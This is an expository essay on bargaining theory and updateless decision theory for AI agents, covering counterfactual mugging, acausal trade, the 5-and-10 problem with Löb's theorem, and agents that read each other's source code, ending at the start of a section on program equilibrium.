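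Folk theorems show that repetition can sustain almost any achievable payoffs that give every player more than their security level, provided the players care enough about the future. This solves enforcement, but the players still have to bargain over which of infinitely many efficient equilibria to play.

The simplest folk theorems also require that the game has no known last round. If players know which round is last, both will defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Real people don't seem to reason this way. In a 1950 experiment at the RAND Corporation, two people played a Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times, and both cooperated in 60 of the rounds. Skyrms discusses several ways to extend the theorems to games of known length, such as assuming that players can follow only fairly simple strategies. He thinks precise results are most likely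 for populations of artificial agents.

Binmore brings back the veil of ignorance to choose among the equilibria. He sees it as a fairness convention that people actually use, in which they ask what they would agree to if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Since nobody enforces the answer, people can reopen the terms after learning their positions. Suppose two people can either toss a coin for 100 units or take 45 each. Each can expect 50 units on average from the toss, so they would choose it if a court would enforce the result and they didn't mind the risk. Without a court, the loser can say that the toss was unfair to them and ask for another. Both can foresee this, so they take 45 each.

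Binmore uses this argument in *Natural Justice* (2005) to settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls. With outside enforcement, he thinks people behind the veil would choose something like Harsanyi's utilitarianism. Without it, they would choose equal gains, which is closer to Rawls's conclusion. The argument explains fairly well why the fairness of an agreement depends on enforcement. But it requires people to share a convention that lets the loser appeal, and two agents that have just met may not have one.

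### Is the starting point fair?

Binmore measures equal gains from the status quo. If A already has 60, B has nothing, and an agreement would raise their total to 100, equal gains give 80/20, counting a unit as worth the same to both. Gauthier's and Nash's rules give the same split, so the choice between the three rules matters less here than whether A's 60 should count in the starting point.

The starting point also affects how Braithwaite's two musicians divide the evenings. If both would play at once without an agreement, Nash's rule gives Matthew 93% of the evenings and Gauthier's rule gives him 64%, based on the payoffs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If both would stay silent instead, his share under Gauthier's rule falls to 56%.

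Gauthier's Lockean proviso bars people from bringing to the bargain any advantage they gained by making someone else worse off than if they had never interacted. A can count the 60 if another supplier offers it, but not if A could get it only by stealing from B. In that case both agents would start from 0 again, and A would get 66.7.

Moehler proposes a different correction in *Minimal Morality*. Everyone starts with at least enough to meet their basic needs, and the parties divide the rest by Nash's rule. If B needs 10 units, the starting point moves from (60, 0) to (60, 10), and the agreement moves from 80/20 to 75/25. Moehler argues that this is the only rational way for people with deep moral disagreements to avoid violence. Messina and Wiens (2020) turn his argument into a formal game in *Morals From Rationality Alone?* and find that it needs assumptions beyond ordinary self-interested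 rationality.

Critics raise the same worry about Gauthier's proviso, since a party strong enough to ignore it seems to have no selfish reason to accept it. Gauthier answers with a story about masters who find it expensive to keep their slaves in line. They free the slaves in return for a promise to go on serving, which at first leaves everyone better off. But the freed slaves soon stop serving, because only the threat of force had made those terms worth accepting. Gauthier concludes that people keep agreements voluntarily only if the starting point was free of coercion. He also thinks constrained maximizers should refuse terms that are far from fair, even if they are better than no agreement.

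Readable code weakens the first part of this answer. The freed slaves could change their minds, but a stronger agent might insist that a weaker one install code that will keep serving it, and then read the code to check that it does. The second part holds up better, because B can show A that its code rejects anything much below 33.3 units. But A can also show B that its code rejects anything below 90, and Gauthier's condition on *p* and *q* doesn't determine which of them should back down.

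## Updateless choice as self-imposed ignorance

Gauthier's bargainers use everything they know about their own positions. Updateless decision theory (UDT), by contrast, roughly recommends that an agent choose as though it didn't know its position, even when it does. The theory grew out of 2009 discussions on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, and its main author is the computer engineer Wei Dai.

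### Choosing a policy

On the usual view, an agent first updates its probabilities based on what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility on its prior (the probabilities it held before observing anything), then takes the action that policy assigns to what it has actually observed.

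Let *E* be a possible history of the world, *M*(*f*, *E*) the prior probability of that history if the agent follows policy *f*, and *U*(*E*) how good the history is by the agent's own values. The agent picks the *f* with the largest value of

*EU*(*f*) = Σ<sub>E</sub> *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*).

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code and a record of everything it has sensed, and it has to choose an output. Its choice also affects anything else in the world that depends on the same algorithm, such as a copy of it or somebody's prediction of it. Dai's first version chose an output only for the record it had actually received. In 2010 he changed it to choose a whole policy at once, meaning an output for every possible record.

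An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an AI watches somebody draw balls from an urn of five red and five white balls, and states the probability of red before each draw. Under the policy with the best average score, the AI states one half for the first ball and, if that ball is red, four ninths for the second, because four of the remaining nine are red. An agent that updated would state the same probabilities. The two approaches lead to different choices when what an agent would do in one case affects its payoff in another.

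### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), five months before Dai's post. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $1,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. You learn about the game just after the coin has landed heads, and you will never meet Omega again.

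| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −100 | 1,000 | 450 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that updates will refuse, since it knows that the coin landed heads and that paying gets it nothing. An updateless agent pays, because paying is part of the policy worth $450. (Nesov's own prize was $10,000, which makes the policy worth $4,950.)

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. If they are right with probability *a*, someone who pays expects 500*a* − 50 and someone who refuses expects 500(1 − *a*), so paying is better when *a* is above 0.55.

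The prior matters more. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega also gives $1,000, and *p* is the prior chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying is then worth $450(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $1,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%. Someone who has met Omega knows they haven't met No-mega, but an updateless agent keeps using the *p* it started with. Another commenter found this obviously wrong, and asked why anyone would use an old probability when they had a new one.

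The usual answer is that anyone who knew about the game before the toss would want to commit to paying. Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. According to *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, this doesn't count against the rule. Meacham thinks this claim has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

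A symmetric version of the game makes a better case for paying. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives $1,000 to anyone who would have paid if it had landed the other way. People who always pay are certain to gain $900, while people who always refuse get nothing. But this doesn't settle whether to pay in the original game, where someone who sees heads and pays just loses $100. LessWrong's reference page on counterfactual mugging calls the original game a mixed-upside case, in which the benefits of updatelessness go to other possible selves. It contrasts this with cases such as Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveler only after predicting that the traveler will pay on reaching town. There, the travelers who would pay are the ones who benefit, because they get rescued.

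### How updatelessness differs from the veil

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that counterfactual mugging takes us most of the way to Rawls. In a passage reproduced in *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018), a poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before that decision, the poor person had resolved to give to the other if he became the rich one, provided that the other would do the same. The question is whether the rich person will now give. Someone who pays Omega in counterfactual mugging might well do so.

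The resemblance is real, but the two kinds of ignorance work differently:

| | Veil of ignorance | Updateless choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is ignorant | Imaginary parties | Nobody, since a real agent sets aside something it knows |
| Of what | Who they are and, for Rawls, what they want | Which of the cases in its prior it is in |
| Whose utility counts | Each party's own for Rawls, everyone's average for Harsanyi | The agent's own, averaged over those cases |
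| What makes the choice binding | A sense of justice, or a court | The agent's own way of choosing |

Rawls relies on a sense of justice to keep people to their agreement, because real people know their places in society and may regret the terms. An updateless agent doesn't regret its policy, because it still ranks policies by its prior after the coin lands heads, and paying still ranks highest. It therefore has no reason to rewrite its code to avoid paying, unlike an agent that regrets a promise.

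However, updatelessness doesn't make anyone else reciprocate. The two farmers in the earlier example learn whose crop will fail before they have signed an insurance contract. If both are updateless, the lucky one might share anyway, since a policy of sharing gives each an expected utility of 7.07 instead of 5. But sharing is just a gift unless the unlucky farmer would have shared in the lucky one's place, and would have done so because the lucky one would. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction makes what the agent receives in one case depend on what it would do in the other. Alexander admits that the poor person may not be able to predict the rich one's thoughts, and may not really have resolved to share before knowing who was poor. Agents that can read each other's code could sometimes solve the first problem, but the second would remain.

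### What an updateless agent would do with the computing time

Suppose A and B are copies of one updateless program, which had even odds of ending up in either position. Each copy wants useful computing time for itself and is indifferent to risk. Every efficient division from 50/50 to 100/0 is worth an average of 50 units across the two positions, as it was for Harsanyi's chooser, so the program is indifferent among them.

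Updateless choice does make a difference when A has its outside option of 60. An ordinary agent in A's position would abandon a 50/50 agreement to gain 10 units. An updateless copy would stay, because a policy of leaving is worth only ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30. So the two copies could keep to a 50/50 division without a court, but they could equally well keep to a 100/0 division.

If a unit is worth more in one position than in the other, the two splits are no longer tied. Suppose each unit that B can use is worth 2 and A's are still worth 1. Then 50/50 is worth 75 and 100/0 is worth 50, so the copy in A's position gives up half the units. If instead A's units are worth 2 and B's are worth 1, 100/0 is worth 100 and 50/50 is worth 75, so the copy in B's position gives up everything.

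Updatelessness leads to insurance when the recipient of a transfer gains more than the giver loses, with the gain and loss weighted by the prior probability of each position. It leads to equality only with a further assumption. The most natural one is that the program is risk-averse. Transfers from the richer position to the poorer one then tend to help the recipient more than they hurt the giver.

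### From another coin toss to another set of values

A and B may be different programs, with A wanting computing time to forecast the weather and B wanting it to design drugs. A can accept that a coin might have landed differently without accepting that A itself might have had B's values.

Agents with different values can still insure each other. Suppose two other agents, C and D, have 50 units each, and there are even odds that the hardware will suit C's work or D's. Each unit is worth 10 to an agent whose work it suits and 1 to an agent whose work it doesn't. If they keep their own units, each can expect ½ × 500 + ½ × 50 = 275. If the agent with the unsuitable hardware hands over all its units, each can expect ½ × 1,000 = 500. If D's willingness to give depends on C's, an updateless C will hand over its units even after learning that the hardware suits D. C does this because D would have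 given C its units if the hardware had suited C, and C doesn't need to care about D's work.

A has no such reason to help B if the only thing that could have been different is whose values it has. The *U* in the expected utility formula is A's utility, and A only wants weather forecasts, so it gets no utility from a history full of successful drug designs. To give B's success any weight, A would have to replace *U* with a sum of the utilities of everyone it might have been. That would change A's values, and A's prior doesn't determine how many drug designs are worth one forecast. Rawls raised much the same objection to Harsanyi's average.

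The example of the copies contains a related problem. Each copy wanted units "for me", and "me" refers to a different copy in each position. Philosophers call such values indexical. Before installation, the program cares equally about both positions, but afterwards each copy cares only about its own. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai writes that the theory avoids this conflict by implicitly assuming that agents don't have indexical values. Humans seem to have them, and Dai lists what to do about this among the theory's open problems. A program that predicted the conflict could rewrite its values before installation so that each copy cared equally about both. But if different people designed A and B, they never had a shared past in which to do this.

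### Bargains made before existence

Could they act as if they had? Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, thinks they have no reason to. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, allows that an agent profits from becoming the sort that pays Omega if it makes the change early enough. But no agent can make a change before it exists. Suppose Omega tells you that you had a 50% chance of being born with radically different values, which you consider stupid. If simulations of both possible people had met beforehand, they might have agreed that whoever was born would serve both sets of values. By the time you exist, though, you know which values you have, and serving the others can only cost you. Armstrong compares this to insurance that somebody offers too late. He adds that an agent that rejects the deal will never have a reason to change its mind. (Some people reject the veil itself for similar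 reasons. Econlib (2014) asks whether following the rules we would accept in ignorance is even a remotely plausible principle, and answers "Not really.")

Whether this argument succeeds depends on why an agent is updateless. Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, considers several reasons. An agent may adopt a general commitment to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to. This covers only problems that arise after the commitment, so it gives an agent "born into" the problem no reason to pay. An agent may also care about what happens in worlds other than its own. This could give an agent born into the problem a reason to pay, if it believes there really is a world where things went the other way.

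Alternatively, the agent may suspect that it is a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction, in which case paying could win the real agent $1,000. This reasoning can also work for an agent born into the problem, but Stastny points out that it may fail when the simulated and real agents have different values. If you want paperclips, Omega could make its prediction by simulating a version of you that wants staplers, which would have no reason to earn money for you. A has a similar difficulty if it imagines that it might have been B.

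Armstrong accepts two exceptions. First, if many agents had agreed to honor bargains made before existence, and punished those who didn't, joining them could be profitable. Second, if the worlds where we were never born are real, and we care about what happens in them, we have reason to make deals with their inhabitants. Armstrong regards such deals as ordinary acausal trade, in which agents who can't affect or communicate with each other still cooperate because each expects the other to do its part.

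In another post in the series, Armstrong works out what would happen if we did admit these bargains. He imagines "waiting souls" who negotiate before anybody knows which agents will exist. They could give every agent's utility the same weight, but then an agent that was almost certain never to exist would count as much as one that was sure to. So Armstrong prefers to weight each agent's utility by its probability of existing. If the first agent exists with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> and the second with probability *p*<sub>2</sub>, both agree to maximize

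*p*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>.

He contrasts this with a rule that gives agents equal weight but counts an agent's utility only if that agent exists. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The table gives the most that each agent would sacrifice, in its own utility, to raise the other's by 1:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain before existence | 0.25 | 4 |
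| Only existing agents count, and the two exist independently | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Only existing agents count, and the two never both exist | 0 | 0 |

The top row has odd consequences. The second agent would give up as much as 4 units of its own utility to provide 1 unit to the first, even in a world where the first agent never existed. Agents with unusual values would spend much of their effort promoting more common values.

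Armstrong suggests that if every possible agent took part, trade might reduce to maximizing a single utility function based on a universal prior. A remark quoted on Issawiki's page about Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* raises a similar possibility, that all sufficiently reflective agents in all possible worlds should adopt one compromise set of preferences. If A and B did this, they would want the same thing and have nothing to bargain over. A's outside option would matter only as another way to use resources. But they would have to start with the same prior and the same way of comparing utilities, and agents that disagreed about either could end up bargaining over that.

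### Nash's rule as a choice about who to be

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of rational agents, has found a way to do without the common scale. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, starts with a chooser who could turn out to be any of several people. Harsanyi's chooser maximizes the average of their expected utilities. Garrabrant's maximizes the average of the logarithms. If *w*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of being person *i*, and *u*<sub>i</sub> is that person's expected utility above some zero point, the chooser maximizes

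Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> log *u*<sub>i</sub>.

This is the same as maximizing the geometric mean, which is the product of the utilities, each raised to the power of its probability. With two people and even odds, this mean is the square root of *u*<sub>1</sub> × *u*<sub>2</sub>. So if both utilities are set to zero at the disagreement point, the chooser picks Nash's solution. Measuring someone's utility in different units only adds a constant to the sum of logarithms, so it doesn't change the choice.

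In the computing example without an outside option, the geometric mean is 50 at 50/50, 49 at 60/40 and 0 at 100/0, so Garrabrant's chooser picks the equal split, while Harsanyi's is indifferent among these splits. Garrabrant's result also depends on the chooser's odds of being each agent. If B could use all 100 units and the chooser had a two-thirds chance of being A, A would get two thirds of them.

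Garrabrant also shows that utilitarianism and egalitarianism agree under some choice of utility scales, if egalitarianism means maximizing the lowest utility. Suppose both agents can use all 100 units, and each unit is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. Maximizing the average utility gives A everything. Maximizing the lowest utility gives A 25 units and B 75, so both have a utility of 75. Nash's rule gives them 50 units each, for utilities of 150 and 50. If we divide A's utilities by 150 and B's by 50, both equal 1 at the Nash division. On these new scales, every division has the same average utility and 50/50 has the highest minimum, so 50/50 maximizes both.

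The general proof starts with the division that maximizes the average logarithm of utility and rescales everyone's utility there to 1. Near 1, a small change in utility changes its logarithm by almost the same amount. So if another option had a higher average utility, mixing in a small chance of it would raise the average logarithm, which is already at its maximum. No option can therefore have an average utility above 1, and since the minimum is never more than the average, no option can have a minimum above 1 either.

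Caspar Oesterheld, a game theory researcher, asked in the comments whether Nash's solution is the only one with this property. Garrabrant replied that it might not be with three or more people, and corrected the post. If one person's scale makes their utility very small, that person always has the lowest utility, so the rule about the minimum barely constrains how to divide things between the others. The solution is unique if everyone must also end up with the same rescaled utility.

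A bigger problem is that an expected utility maximizer wouldn't choose this way. Suppose the only options are to give all 100 units to A or all 100 to B, and both can use them. Under either option, the geometric mean of the two agents' utilities is 0. A fair coin toss gives each agent an expected utility of 50, so its geometric mean is 50. Garrabrant's chooser therefore prefers the toss to both of its possible outcomes, which an expected utility maximizer never does. Once the coin has landed, the chooser would also want to toss it again, unless it kept to its original policy as an updateless agent would. Dai's theory doesn't recommend this preference for the toss, though it may be the right answer to a question about fairness, since many people think a toss is fairer than simply picking a winner.

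Other commenters objected to the veil itself. Charlie Steiner argued that people don't literally have utility functions, so somebody has to choose a model of what they want. An agent could use its knowledge of who it is to choose a model that favors it, despite the veil. Anthony DiGiovanni imagined a world where nearly all agents are machines that want paperclips and feel nothing. We might have reason to make paperclips for them if they have as much power as everyone else, but DiGiovanni doubts that we do if they are all shut in a box. This suggests that the reason to compromise comes from the machines' bargaining power, which a veil is supposed to hide.

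Bargaining power also affects the outcome through the choice of zero point. Garrabrant describes the zero point as a kind of default world and doesn't settle how to find it. If A's zero point is the 60 it could get elsewhere rather than 0, the chooser picks 80/20, as Nash's bargainers would with full knowledge of their positions. Not knowing whether you will be A or B doesn't determine which zero point to use.

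## What an agent learns from its own source code

An updateless agent chooses as though it didn't know which case it is in. This is easy to picture when the agent ignores the result of a coin toss. An agent that has read its own source code has more to ignore, because it may have worked out from the code what it wants and even what it is about to do.

### How a program can contain its own text

The simplest way for a program to read its own code is to open the file that holds it. It can also do without the file, though this looks impossible at first. A program that quoted itself in full would have to quote the quotation too, and so on forever. Quining, a trick named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, avoids this by using one piece of text twice. It even works in English:

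> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version, the recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computable procedure *Q*(*x*, *y*) that takes the text *x* of a program and another input *y*, there is a program *e* that, given *y*, does exactly what *Q*(*e*, *y*) does. So a programmer can include the step "get my own source code" in any program. Two programs can refer to each other in a similar way. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses a closely related theorem to define an agent that looks for proofs about its own output.

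An agent can have its own source code and still not know what it will do. If it runs itself to find out, it never finishes, because each run starts another, as with Danielson's programs that run each other. It has to reason about the code instead, for example by looking for proofs.

### Values, resources and choices

B's code may contain the rule that units beyond the first 50 are worthless to B. Information about B's resources, such as its bank balance, is more likely to come from inputs than from the code. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also points out that an AI could know its source code perfectly without perfectly knowing the hardware it runs on.

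B's code and inputs also determine what B will do, unless B uses randomness. In standard Bayesian theory, an agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that knows its code and inputs already knows its own choice. But real programs have limited time, and as Soares and Fallenstein note, even a reasoner that knows a program's code and the laws of logic can be uncertain what the program outputs.

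If B knows its values and resources, it has a reason to favor some terms over others, which the veil of ignorance is meant to prevent. A separate problem is that knowing which option it will choose can stop B from comparing its options sensibly.

### The 5-and-10 problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only wants money. It should take the $10. But suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. The usual way to evaluate taking the $10 is to calculate the expected payoff given that the agent takes it, which involves dividing by the probability that it does. That probability is 0, so the expected payoff is undefined.

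An agent that relies on proofs may get a misleading answer. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", with *x* greater than *y*. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

This seems safe, since the $5 isn't worth more. But in formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The trouble arises as follows:

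1. Suppose S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this itself, because it has its own code and a description of the situation.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a proof system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, S is true", it can also prove S.
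5. So S is provable, and the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Each step is valid and S is true in the logician's sense, but the agent uses S as a claim about what would happen if it took the $10, and that claim is false. Thinking for longer doesn't help. A bargainer could make the same mistake. B might settle for 20 units because it had proved that demanding 33 would get it nothing, when the proof relied only on the fact that B wasn't going to demand 33.

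The agent's odd design treats the two bills differently, but changing that doesn't reliably fix the problem. If the agent tried short proofs first and acted on whichever it found first, it would take the $10, because the sensible proof is very short. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev explains in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) that this can fail if a long calculation has to run before the $10 is paid out. The sensible proof has to follow the calculation, while the misleading proof can skip it and may now be shorter. If the calculation ended in a payment of $0 instead, the agent might correctly take the $5, but for the wrong reason.

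Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the mistake to the agent's knowledge of the order in which it looks for proofs. Suppose the agent first tries to prove that the $5 bill is worth $5 and that the $10 bill is worth $0. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it would record the $10 as worth $0 and so wouldn't take it. By Löb's theorem, this is enough for it to prove that it won't take the $10. If it instead starts with the highest possible payoff for both bills, it takes the $10.

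### Repairs and their costs

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair, which they call "playing chicken with the universe", in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately, which makes the proof's conclusion false. A proof system that never proves falsehoods therefore can't contain such a proof, and the agent can't be misled by one.

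Starting with the highest payoffs has the same effect, and Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best choice for simple agents of this kind. But the repair has several costs. It requires an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do in general. The agent also seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. (Later versions based on provability logic need neither the oracle nor the explicit rule, but they only cover problems that this logic can express.)

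Soares and Fallenstein add that the method can go wrong when an agent applies it to another program. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", although "High" would yield more than "Medium" and "Medium" more than "Low". An agent using the method may conclude that "Medium" is the program's best option, because anything follows from the false assumption that the program outputs "Medium". So a bargainer couldn't rely on this method to work out what its counterpart would have gained by acting differently.

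Another idea is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, but uncertainty alone doesn't make its expectations reasonable. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent always goes left. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and other things would go badly too. Going right therefore looks terrible to the agent, even if it is the better choice.

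The agent could instead try each action at random once in a while and learn what happens. This works for the two bills. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* bases a repair on a similar observation, that the agent's estimates become correct as soon as it gives any probability to taking the $10. However, a random action may have different results from a settled policy. *Embedded Agency* imagines an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A rare random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer can't predict it or forgives it as a fluke, but an applicant with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job. Similarly, if A occasionally demanded 90 units at random, it would learn how B responds to a random demand, but B might respond quite differently to code that always demands 90.

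Another option is to weaken the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way. Löb's theorem assumes, roughly, that agents know everything they can prove, know what follows from what they know, and, when they know something, know that they know it. The paper offers two logics that avoid the contradiction, but any such logic has to give up some part of these assumptions.

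The $10 bill example in *Embedded Agency* shows how hard it is to work out what would happen if a program did something that it doesn't do. An agent has to do this to choose between demands. The paper doesn't predict that intelligent machines will leave $10 bills on the table.

### Being updateless about mathematics

A program's output follows mathematically from its code and inputs, just as the digits of pi follow from the definition of pi. An agent therefore has to be updateless about mathematical facts to choose as though it hadn't read its own code.

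The usual test is counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi in place of the coin, which *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls counterlogical mugging. Omega asks you for $100 if the digit is odd, and if it is even, gives you $1,000 provided you would have paid the $100. Before you calculate the digit, you might think odd and even equally likely, so paying is the better policy, as it was with the coin. Suppose you then calculate it and find that it is odd. An agent that is updateless only about its observations now refuses to pay, while one that is also updateless about mathematics pays, because it still judges policies by the beliefs it had before the calculation.

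Those earlier beliefs are harder to define than beliefs about a coin, because the digit, unlike the result of a coin toss, couldn't have been different without breaking the laws of arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic we should imagine failing if the digit were different, and what else would change as a result, but they find no satisfactory answer. In practice, an agent also needs to think for a while before it has sensible beliefs about long calculations, and it might learn something in the process that it would have preferred to set aside.

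### Learning and strategic advantage

An agent might not want its actions to depend on what it knows. In a card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability *p* that it is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But Bob knows how she thinks, so if she always shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1. Showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing her card costs 25 cents.

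Knowing what a counterpart will do can be a disadvantage too. Soares and Fallenstein describe Slepnev's version of the Nash demand game, in which a human and an updateless agent each demand a whole number of dollars out of $10. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human has heard this and demands $9. The agent predicts that demand and demands $1. The better predictor gets only $1 because its choice depends on the human's.

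Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that this trade-off is fundamental. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi is useful if, say, a quiz show host asks for it. But an agent that lets its choices depend on the digit loses the benefit of coordinating with the version of itself that would have found a different digit. If the agent knew where each benefit would arise, it could plan to use the digit on the quiz show and ignore it when Omega asks for money. Usually it doesn't know this in advance, and the same trade-off applies to every fact it could learn.

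Soto argues that an agent can't simply learn everything and then decide what to use, because its procedure for deciding would itself depend on everything it had learned. Suppose B reads A's code and finds that A will demand 80 units whatever B does. If B decides whether to ignore this demand based on what it has read, it will settle for 20 units, since refusing would leave it with nothing. A could have predicted that, which gives A a reason to have such code. If B would ignore the demand no matter what it read, then it made that decision before reading, and the information played no part in it.

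Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop updateless ideas, objected that updateless agents never need to avoid information, because they respond to what they learn as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that the trade-off concerns whether an agent's *actions* depend on the information. Yudkowsky seems right that the agent doesn't have to remain ignorant, but it still has to choose how to respond based on its prior. That prior may be a bad guide, and two agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve this, since making a Go program smarter makes it more likely to beat a human but no more likely to beat a copy of itself.

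Another commenter suggested updating on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but it would refuse to pay in the digit version of the mugging, a loss the commenter was willing to accept. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation isn't sharp, and that other agents might not respect it. Reading source code involves both, since B observes the text of A's program but has to calculate what the program will do.

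A third objection was that information should never hurt an agent, because the agent can always do what it would have done without the information. Soto replied that guaranteeing this for every prior would require complete updatelessness, although it may be achievable for particular priors.

### Choosing a policy early

Abram Demski had already proposed a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses these early probabilities to choose a policy for how to use the better ones it will have later. For example, the policy might be to take whichever action looks best at that point, or to pay Omega regardless of what the digit turns out to be.

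With some random exploration, such an agent learns to take the $10. It also pays in the digit version of the mugging, as long as the digit is too hard to calculate in the early stage. It doesn't have to decide which facts to use and which to ignore, because its policy can include a response to each possible discovery.

The main difficulty is deciding when to stop the early stage. An agent that stops too soon chooses a policy based on wild beliefs, while one that stops too late has already learned what it wanted to set aside. Demski offers no principled way to choose and calls the method a "dirty trick". The method also appears to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as a random experiment. The agent eventually finds an argument, again based on Löb's theorem, that convinces it never to cross deliberately, although doing so would be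 safe.

Using this method, B would think about bargaining in general, decide how to respond to each program A might have, and only then work out what A's program does. This could protect B from the code that demands 80. But A may have stopped to choose its policy earlier or later than B did, and Demski expects such differences to change the outcome dramatically.

### Same code, different inputs

The analysis is simpler if both agents run the same code and differ only in their inputs, like the two copies that divided the computing time earlier. Until each copy reads its input, "you are A" or "you are B", both do the same calculation. If they choose a policy before then, they choose the same one, much as people behind the veil of ignorance do.

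Identical code also prevents incompatible demands. The policy might be to demand 60 as A and 40 as B, or 50 in either position. In each case the demands add up to 100, because a single calculation produced both demands. The copies don't need to communicate, trust each other or care about each other's success. If their inputs were identical too, they could only make equal demands and could get at most 50 each.

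This reasoning assumes that each copy treats its choice as settling what the other does. Many decision theorists reject that assumption and think it is rational to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma even against an exact copy, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Soares and Fallenstein reply that this argument relies on impossible cases in which identical programs act differently. With the payoffs used earlier, the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each, so a program that knows it is facing its copy does better by cooperating.

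The copies also have to recognize each other. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this may be difficult if one is written in a different programming language or somebody has deliberately obscured its code. Near-copies are harder still. If another agent has a 90% chance of making the same choice as you, whichever you choose, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Cooperation remains better as long as the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%, but there is no accepted method for deriving that chance from two pieces of code. An agent might learn it from experience. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so what they learn about themselves can be evidence about others.

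None of this puts A and B behind a veil of ignorance if their code is different. A can choose the policy it would want if it were equally likely to be either agent, but this determines only A's demand. B's demand depends on B's code, which may not include this reasoning. In the discussion of the 2011 chicken rule, one participant called the case of identical programs with identical payoffs trivial. The participant found the case of different programs moderately difficult, and wrote that "we have no foothold at all" when payoffs are different.

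Designers could create some common code on purpose. For example, two companies might buy the same negotiating program and give it their different goals as inputs. The program could then choose a policy before reading the goals, though it would need a way to weigh one company's gains against the other's, as Harsanyi's chooser did. Each company could still replace its copy with a program that demands more, but to decide whether to do so, it would need to know how the original responds when it reads code that differs from its own. If the original insisted on a 50/50 split, a replacement that demanded 80 would leave both sides with nothing. If the original gave way, the replacement would profit.

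## Program equilibrium: agreements enforced by reading code

Suppose two companies use the same negotiating program, and each wonders what would happen if it replaced its own copy. Game theorists study such situations as program games, in which programs read each other's code and then act for the players.

### How the game works

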